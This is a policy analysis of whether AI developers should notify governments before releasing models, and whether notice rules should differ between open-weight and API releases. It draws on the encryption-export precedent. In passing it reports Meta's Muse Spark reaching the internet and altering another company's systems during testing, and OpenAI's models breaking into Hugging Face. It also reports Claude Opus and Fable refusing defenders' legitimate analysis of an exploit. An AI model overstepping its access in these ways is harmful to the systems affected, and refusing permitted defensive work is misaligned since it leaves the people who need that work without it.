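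A law that requires notice 30 days before publication in effect creates a waiting period. Lawmakers could avoid this by tying the deadline to the developer's decision to release, for instance by requiring notice within three days of setting a release date and always before the upload. Moonshot announced the date for Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days ahead, so such a rule would often give officials some warning. But the warning would be less dependable because a developer could put off its decision until the last minute.

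| Duty | Can the developer publish when it is ready? | Legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Notify at the time of publication | Yes | Low |
| Notify soon after setting a release date | Yes | Uncertain, mainly because officials might apply pressure |
| Notify a fixed number of days before publication | No, it has to wait | Higher |
| Obtain permission | Only if officials agree | Highest |

The contents of the notice matter too, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts are more lenient when the government requires businesses to disclose plain facts. The Center for Democracy & Technology adds that a required disclosure is easier to defend if it goes to a regulator rather than the public, and if it covers what a model does rather than the opinions it expresses. It would therefore be safer to require a company to report its model's score on a hacking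 test than its score on a hate speech test.

Requiring developers to give officials access to the weights would be much more intrusive. The best compromise is probably to require developers to disclose the release date, the release mode and existing test results, but to leave access to the weights voluntary. If a developer refused access, officials would lose their best means of checking its claims.

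### How export law treats published weights

Export controls cover information as well as goods (Cremean, 2026), so they could in principle apply to weights. But they generally exclude software and technology that anyone can obtain. A developer may therefore need a licence to send unpublished weights to one foreign company, but does not need one to release them to the whole world.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published on 13 January 2025, kept this approach. It created a new export category for the weights of certain closed models but excluded published weights, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The rule therefore gave officials no notice of open-weight releases. In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

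### The encryption notices

The government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000, before the Ninth Circuit could rehear Bernstein's case. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let people publish encryption source code without a review if they told the Commerce Department where it was online or sent a copy. An email was enough, and only the first publisher had to send one. By 2002 publishers also had to notify a coordinator at the NSA.

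The Department of Justice's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2002) explains that the notices gave the government "some notice of what encryption it may encounter" when it collected foreign intelligence. Officials wanted to know about the software, not to stop anyone from publishing it. The email was due by the time of publication, so it could arrive minutes before the code went online. The rule is therefore a precedent for making developers report a release, but not for making them report it weeks ahead.

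Bernstein kept suing, and in *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Reply to Defendants' Opposition* (2002) he complained that the government was demanding copies of what he showed to foreigners, even in private. At a conference in Canada in October 2001, he held back software that he would otherwise have worked on with an Irish colleague. He could have notified officials about the original program before he left, but not about the experimental versions he wrote on the way.

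Bernstein had also said that he might have to send as many as 3,000 notices a year for changes to his web pages. The Department of Justice replied that it wanted notice only of programs with new algorithms, and that the rules didn't restrict discussion at open conferences. In July 2003 Judge Patel ruled that Bernstein lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue, and did not decide whether the notice duty was constitutional.

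The Commerce Department dropped the duty to give notice for most public encryption code in March 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) says the change was meant to reduce the burden on exporters while still meeting national security goals, and estimates that it would cut the number of notices by 80%. The duty still applies to "non-standard" cryptography, meaning methods that no recognised standards body has approved and nobody has otherwise published. Under the Bureau's *Encryption items*, the publisher of such code must tell Commerce and the NSA where it is, and again if it moves.

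Goodwin's *Spring Cleaning* (2021), a law firm's summary of the change, calls the old duty "constitutionally suspect" and says that individuals, startups and smaller companies often overlooked it. The duty was easy to overlook because it covered any source code that used encryption, even if the encryption came from somebody else's library. Publishers who did comply had to send another email whenever they moved the code to a new address.

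Neither Commerce nor the NSA appears to have published an account of what the notices achieved. The 2021 change suggests that most of them weren't worth requiring, because the government kept the requirement only for unfamiliar cryptography, from which it had the most to learn. A notice duty for weights would likewise be most useful if it covered only the few models from which officials could learn something new.

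The Commerce Department could copy the old encryption mechanism by keeping powerful published weights under export control unless the developer sent a notice. It could do so quickly, because export law exempts such rules from the usual public consultation. But a developer that sent no notice would need a licence, and Bernstein argued in 2002 that the notice requirement for encryption could not be separated from licensing. A separate reporting law that fined developers for failing to notify, without requiring a licence, would be easier to defend.

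### Fine-tuners, small labs and universities

It is clear who must give notice when a company first publishes a large model, but less clear when thousands of people publish altered versions. The encryption rule put the duty on the first publisher. A changed program needed a new notice if it used a new algorithm that turned the same input into a different output. That test was clear for encryption but would be useless for AI, because almost any fine-tuning changes some of a model's answers.

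A better rule would put the duty on the original developer. Someone who altered the model would have to give notice only after adding a great deal of training, or after finding that the new version crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. One possible cutoff for added training comes from the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which generally treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

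Such a cutoff would exempt nearly all fine-tuners. It would also exempt people who remove safeguards, but few of them would give notice anyway.

A computation threshold like the one in President Biden's 2023 order would also exempt most small labs and universities from the duty to give notice. NTIA warns that government monitoring could be especially costly for smaller companies.

Biology is the difficult exception because a university laboratory could build a dangerous model with little computation. Lawmakers could set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, as Biden's order did, and ask for a one-page form. Noncommercial researchers have stronger free-speech claims than companies, so it may be legally safer for the agencies that fund them to make notice a condition of their grants, although grant conditions can also raise free-speech problems.

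### Leaks and pressure

The damage from a leak depends on what the developer has sent. A leaked release date does little harm, and some developers already announce theirs. Attackers could use leaked test results to decide which model to wait for, and the results could also expose trade secrets. Leaked weights would amount to an early release. Officials should therefore receive only a short notice by default. If the developer agrees to let them test the weights, they should do so on secure machines that the developer controls.

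Informal pressure is harder to prevent, because an official who knows about a planned release can phone the developer, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly did before the launch of GPT-5.6. A company that wants government contracts or fears export controls may give in even if the law lets it publish. Such pressure might stop a dangerous release, but it would also let officials avoid the safeguards that courts expect of a formal restraint.

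The law could require officials to put any request for delay in writing, with reasons, and could allow a developer to publish if it hears nothing. These rules wouldn't stop every informal threat, but they would give the developer something to show a court.

### Catching a breach before the upload

Officials would usually discover a breach when the weights appeared online, too late to prevent the release. They might hear earlier from an employee, or from a cloud company that had noticed an unusually large training run. But reports of large training runs could miss a model like GLM-5.3.

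Hosting platforms could ask anyone who uploads a very large model for proof of notice. This would catch companies that forget to give notice, much as the WizardLM-2 team forgot to run a toxicity test. It would not cover weights shared by torrent, and a check based on file size could miss a small but dangerous biology model.

Enforcement would therefore mostly mean fining companies after a violation. That could work reasonably well for a bare notice duty, because a large company would gain almost nothing by failing to send an email and could lose a lot from a fine. It would work less well for a long waiting period, since a developer racing a rival might decide that an early release was worth the fine. It would hardly work for anonymous publishers, which is another reason to limit the duty to a few identifiable companies.

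### Publishing from abroad

Congress could apply the duty to American companies wherever they upload their weights, and probably to foreign developers that do business in the United States. It could do little to enforce the duty against a foreign laboratory with no American assets. NTIA notes that restrictions could push investment and talent to more permissive countries, though few developers would move just to avoid giving notice.

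The government could also bar American cloud companies from hosting a foreign model unless its developer had given notice. Developers that want American customers would have a reason to comply, but if a developer didn't, anyone could still download its weights.

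## Should notice rules differ by release mode?

Notice rules should differ by release mode, but only slightly. The law should require notice for any model above a set capability level, whether open or closed, and a second, fuller notice before a developer publishes such a model's weights. Exempting open weights would leave officials uninformed about the releases they can do least about afterwards. Requiring every developer to host its model first would give more warning, but it would be expensive for small developers.

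Few people in the debate over open weights have said whether notice rules should differ by release mode. In the summer of 2026 they argued mainly about banning Chinese open models, and someone who opposes a ban may not object to a notice requirement.

### Exempting open weights

The US government's August framework, as reported, is the clearest example of an exemption. MacCarthy attributes it partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. That campaign included the 24 July letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang led the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

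In the letter, which Microsoft hosts, the signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix more flaws in a model they can examine. They add that closed models can be breached too, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to tie protections to demonstrated harms.

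These are all arguments against bans and restrictions. The letter doesn't mention notice, and a duty to tell the government about a release is not obviously the kind of restriction the signatories oppose. OpenAI signed the letter and also wants the government to test the most capable models before release.

Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open weights. Fortune's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026) points out that wider use could raise sales of Nvidia's chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computers that many customers use to run open models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter*, the model developers among the first signatories, including Meta and Mistral, had all already published weights. Google and OpenAI joined later, although both depend on selling access to closed models.

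Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems and give other countries the lead in open ones. It also warns of regulatory capture, since a market with only a few closed providers could let those companies shape the rules to keep rivals out. Brookings is a research institution that relies on outside funders, and the commentary gives its author's own view. It does not discuss notice. A notice duty would penalise open weights only if closed models had a lighter one.

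### One rule for all capable models

In his 27 July reply to the letter, published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei accepts that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposes a ban on them. But he doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he says a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while building defences would take years even if everything went well.

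Amodei wants mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with weaker ones exempt. He writes that whether open models add risk should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance", which counts against a law that assumes open weights need stricter treatment. A testing duty implies some notice, because testers have to know about a model before they can test it, but Amodei doesn't say how early developers should give it. His company, Anthropic, sells access to closed models, so it would benefit from rules that burdened open rivals, though this rule would bind Anthropic too.

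MacCarthy, a Georgetown academic rather than a developer, also supports equal treatment, but for a different reason. He writes about risk reviews rather than notice periods, and he considers publishing the weights a separate business decision that shouldn't excuse a company from reducing a model's risks. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1 was closed and went on sale through an API on 9 July. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that during testing the model had reached the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should exempt 1.2 from the tests that 1.1 needed. He would also make compliance a condition of selling any model in the United States, which he thinks would strengthen the US position in safety talks with China.

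OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes the most detailed version of a single rule. The most capable models would have to undergo an evaluation by CAISI before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release, and if it missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says the rules should cover a handful of well-resourced laboratories and shouldn't become "open-weights policy by another name". OpenAI sells closed models and publishes some open ones. Its plan would also replace state frontier safety laws with a single federal law, which would simplify compliance for OpenAI.

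The deadline is a weak point. Khan (2026) observes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security + Technology commentary on OpenAI's plan, that the duty is effective only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Late results would help less with an open-weight model than with an API model, which the provider could still restrict.

### Earlier or fuller notice before weights

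None of the parties above asks for earlier notice before an open-weight release. The nearest proposal, from Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, is that developers should open a model only as far as the evidence of its safety justifies. Most models could stay fully open. Above a set threshold, a developer might give the weights only to credentialed researchers, as UK Biobank does with medical data, or let people experiment with the model in a closed environment without access to the weights.

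In their shorter article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel ask for stricter conditions before release as models become more advanced. They also want to avoid a two-tier system in the EU, in which regulators examine closed models rigorously while equally capable open ones get little oversight. Their proposals cover what a developer should have to show before publishing a model, but not when it should tell a government.

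A single rule would require fuller tests for open weights if testers had to examine each model in the form people could use. They would test an API model with the provider's filters and published weights without safeguards. OpenAI's plan to have CAISI assess the risk of "the deployed system" could lead to the same result, but a law would need to make this requirement explicit. Otherwise a developer could submit an open-weight model for testing with filters that downloaders don't have to use.

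### Hosting before publishing

Thinking Machines, led by Mira Murati, sets out the best-developed plan for hosted-first releases in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Access begins with a limited group on a monitored API, widens to the public, and may eventually include the weights. Along the way, vetted defenders could fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and safety researchers could study its inner workings.

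Thinking Machines would move a model to the next stage only when the evidence supported it, and a model might never reach open weights. The company hasn't yet settled what evidence would be enough, and it does not propose making its policy law. One of the middle stages is a product it sells, a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker.

Thinking Machines didn't apply the whole sequence to its own Inkling model. Inkling's full weights were available at its announcement in July, while those of the smaller Inkling-Small were due after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company had concluded that neither model was likely to add material risk beyond existing open models. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. The company also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, and these did no better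 than existing open models on biological, chemical and hacking tasks. Hosting such a model for months before releasing its weights would have delayed users for little benefit.

### Three releases under four rules

None of the parties specifies exactly what a developer would have to do, so the four rules below use invented deadlines. All four rules apply only to models above a set level of hacking or biological ability.

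- Exemption: 30 days' notice before an API launch, and none before publishing weights.
- Single rule: 30 days' notice before a model's first release, in either mode.
- Fuller notice: 30 days before an API launch, and 90 days before publishing weights, with the results of worst-case tests.
- Hosted-first: 30 days' notice before an API launch, then at least 90 days on the API before the weights come out.

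Suppose three American developers are preparing releases. A start-up plans to publish a small general-purpose model that is much less capable than models people can already download. A larger company wants to publish the weights of a near-frontier model on 1 September, without offering an API first. A third company will offer a frontier model only through its API from 1 March, then publish the weights on 1 September.

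| Rule | Weak open model | Open model near the frontier | Closed frontier model, weights six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Nothing | Nothing | Notice by 30 January, nothing before the weights |
| Single rule | Nothing | Notice by 2 August | Notice by 30 January, nothing before the weights |
| Fuller notice | Nothing | Notice and worst-case tests by 3 June | Notice by 30 January, then notice and worst-case tests by 3 June |
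| Hosted-first | Nothing | Notice by 2 August, API from 1 September, weights from 30 November | Notice by 30 January, weights allowed from 30 May |

The weak model is an easy case because every rule exempts it, but the start-up still needs a way to know that its model is below the threshold. A short standard test would usually be enough for a general-purpose model, though not for a specialised biology model.

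The rules differ most clearly for the model near the frontier. Under the exemption, officials get no notice, even though this release may add more than any other to what criminals can download. The other rules give defenders different amounts of time to prepare. At the deployment rate Commey assumed, defenders would have a 19% chance of finishing in 30 days and a 46% chance in 90. Hosted-first gives them 120 days between the notice and the release of the weights, and a 56% chance of finishing, with use of the model for the last 90 days. These figures assume that officials warn defenders on the first day, which they probably wouldn't.

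How a law defines its threshold could matter more than the length of notice. A framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A smaller company could therefore publish a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 without having any duties under the framework. In July, Amodei asked for tests of "all sufficiently capable models", which would include that company's model. The framework also suggests that a capability threshold may become necessary as dangerous models get cheaper to train.

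These rules also have no effect on foreign developers that ignore them, and Chinese laboratories publish most of the open-weight models near the frontier. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it also has an interest in preventing them.

The third release shows a gap in the single rule. Officials learn about the model in January and may test it as an API product, with its filters on. The company doesn't have to contact them again before September, when the weights are released and people can remove those filters. The hosted-first exemption has the same gap. It guarantees the months on the API, but unless the developer must also report what it learned and when it will release the weights, officials may be no better informed in August than in March.

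### A fresh notice when the developer gives up control

The simplest way to close that gap is to require a new notice when a developer gives up a means of control. Developers often give up control in stages. A company might open a limited preview to the public, let customers fine-tune the model, install copies on customers' machines, and finally publish the weights.

If every such step needed a notice, officials would receive a lot of paperwork about changes the developer could reverse the next day. Thinking Machines notes that hosted fine-tuning allows more misuse than ordinary API access, but the provider can still monitor users and cut them off. The duty to give notice should therefore begin when copies of the weights go to people the developer can't reliably force to delete them. That covers publication and large gated downloads, which can leak, as LLaMA did. It needn't cover a cloud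 company that hosts the model under contract and can shut it down on request.

Anthropic's framework comes close to this idea. It would require developers to publish a new system card, a report on a model's abilities and tests, when they deploy a model under "materially weaker safeguards" than an earlier one of similar or greater ability. Publishing the weights of a model that has run behind filters seems to fit that description, although the framework never mentions open weights. But the card is due at deployment, so officials and defenders might not see it until the day of the upload. OpenAI's plan would set thresholds for when later versions of a model need another evaluation. In the third release the version hasn't changed, so the law would also have to treat a change of release mode as a trigger.

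The second notice could be short, because officials would already know the model. It should give them:

- the planned date for the weights
- serious misuse and successful jailbreaks that the provider has seen since launch
- incidents during testing that came to light after the first notice
- results from versions without safeguards
- an up-to-date comparison with models that people can already download

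Comparing the model with the open-weight models available in September might change everyone's view of the release, and nobody can know in January how good those will be. Open-weight models have recently lagged by about four to five months in hacking ability, so by September the weights might add little. If no open model has caught up, publishing the weights would give attackers something new, and defenders should hear about it.

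Muse Spark shows why incidents belong in the notice. Version 1.1 had been out for nearly four weeks before the public learned what it had done in testing. If Meta had published that version's weights in July, people would have downloaded them without knowing about the incident. With a hosted model, such information has time to come out before the developer makes the irreversible decision to release the weights.

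A developer that publishes weights without an API stage gives up all control at once. It would send only one notice, which would have to contain the worst-case tests but couldn't include any experience from customers.

### Delay

How much a notice period hurts a developer depends on whether the developer has to delay the release. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind closed models in general ability when its weights came out. If Moonshot had published the weights 90 days later, the model would have been about six months behind and would have attracted fewer users. A developer can avoid much of this delay by giving notice while it is still finishing the model. OpenAI similarly did much of its gpt-oss testing on a near-final version. Early notice isn't possible if the developer doesn't decide to publish the weights until training is complete.

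Delay can hurt defenders as well. According to Brookings, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, staff there tried to analyse the attack with Claude Opus and Fable, but both refused much of the work because their safeguards didn't distinguish studying an exploit from launching one. The staff then turned to a compressed version of the open-weight GLM-5.2, which helped them work out what had happened.

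A hosted-first rule would keep new models of this kind from defenders for at least three months, unless the provider gave them a less restricted version. Defenders would still have older open models, as Hugging Face did, which reduces the harm. But the delay is a good reason not to require a hosted period for models that add little risk.

A notice due soon after the developer sets a release date would be easier to defend in US courts than a fixed 90-day period. Officials would be less certain how much warning they would get, but the notice would contain more information, which would partly make up for this. In the third release, they would also have already had months to study the model.

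### Small developers and market concentration

Khan describes mandatory evaluations as a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches as it enters the frontier tier. Whether they keep start-ups out depends on where the threshold is and who pays for the tests. A start-up that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford to write a notice. It might struggle to pay specialists for months of worst-case biology tests, so the government could offer to run them.

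Hosted-first is the hardest rule for a small developer to follow. Thinking Machines already has the servers, but a small developer would have to pay for enough hardware to serve the public before it could give its model away. A cloud company could host the model instead, but the rule would then make open developers more dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which would work against the competition that the letter's signatories and Brookings want to protect.

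An exemption spares open developers these costs but may not help them sell their models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports a concern that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models if the government doesn't review open ones. A hospital choosing between a reviewed model and an unreviewed one might well pick the first, even if the second is just as safe. If one rule covered both kinds of release, open developers could point to the same review as closed developers.

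### Choosing the mode with the lighter duty

Any difference between the rules gives developers a reason to prefer one release mode. With an exemption, the company in the third release could avoid its January notice by publishing the weights in March. It would lose much of its API income, so it probably wouldn't do this just to save a month. But a company that already planned to publish the weights in September might publish them in March instead, and the public would lose six months in which the provider could still have withdrawn the model.

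Heavier duties for weights push developers the other way. Some would publish later, and some would keep their models closed permanently, especially if the tests were expensive or officials used the notice to press for changes. Erring in this direction is better for safety, because a closed model can still be opened later, but it would leave universities, hospitals and small companies with fewer good models to run themselves. A second notice that mostly reuses tests the developer should have done anyway would create only a weak incentive to delay or stay closed, while a compulsory three months of hosting would create a stronger one.

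The single rule avoids this problem only if it applies separately to each release mode. If it applies only to a model's first release, a developer can offer the model through an API for a day, with strong filters and a reassuring test report, and then publish the weights without advance notice.
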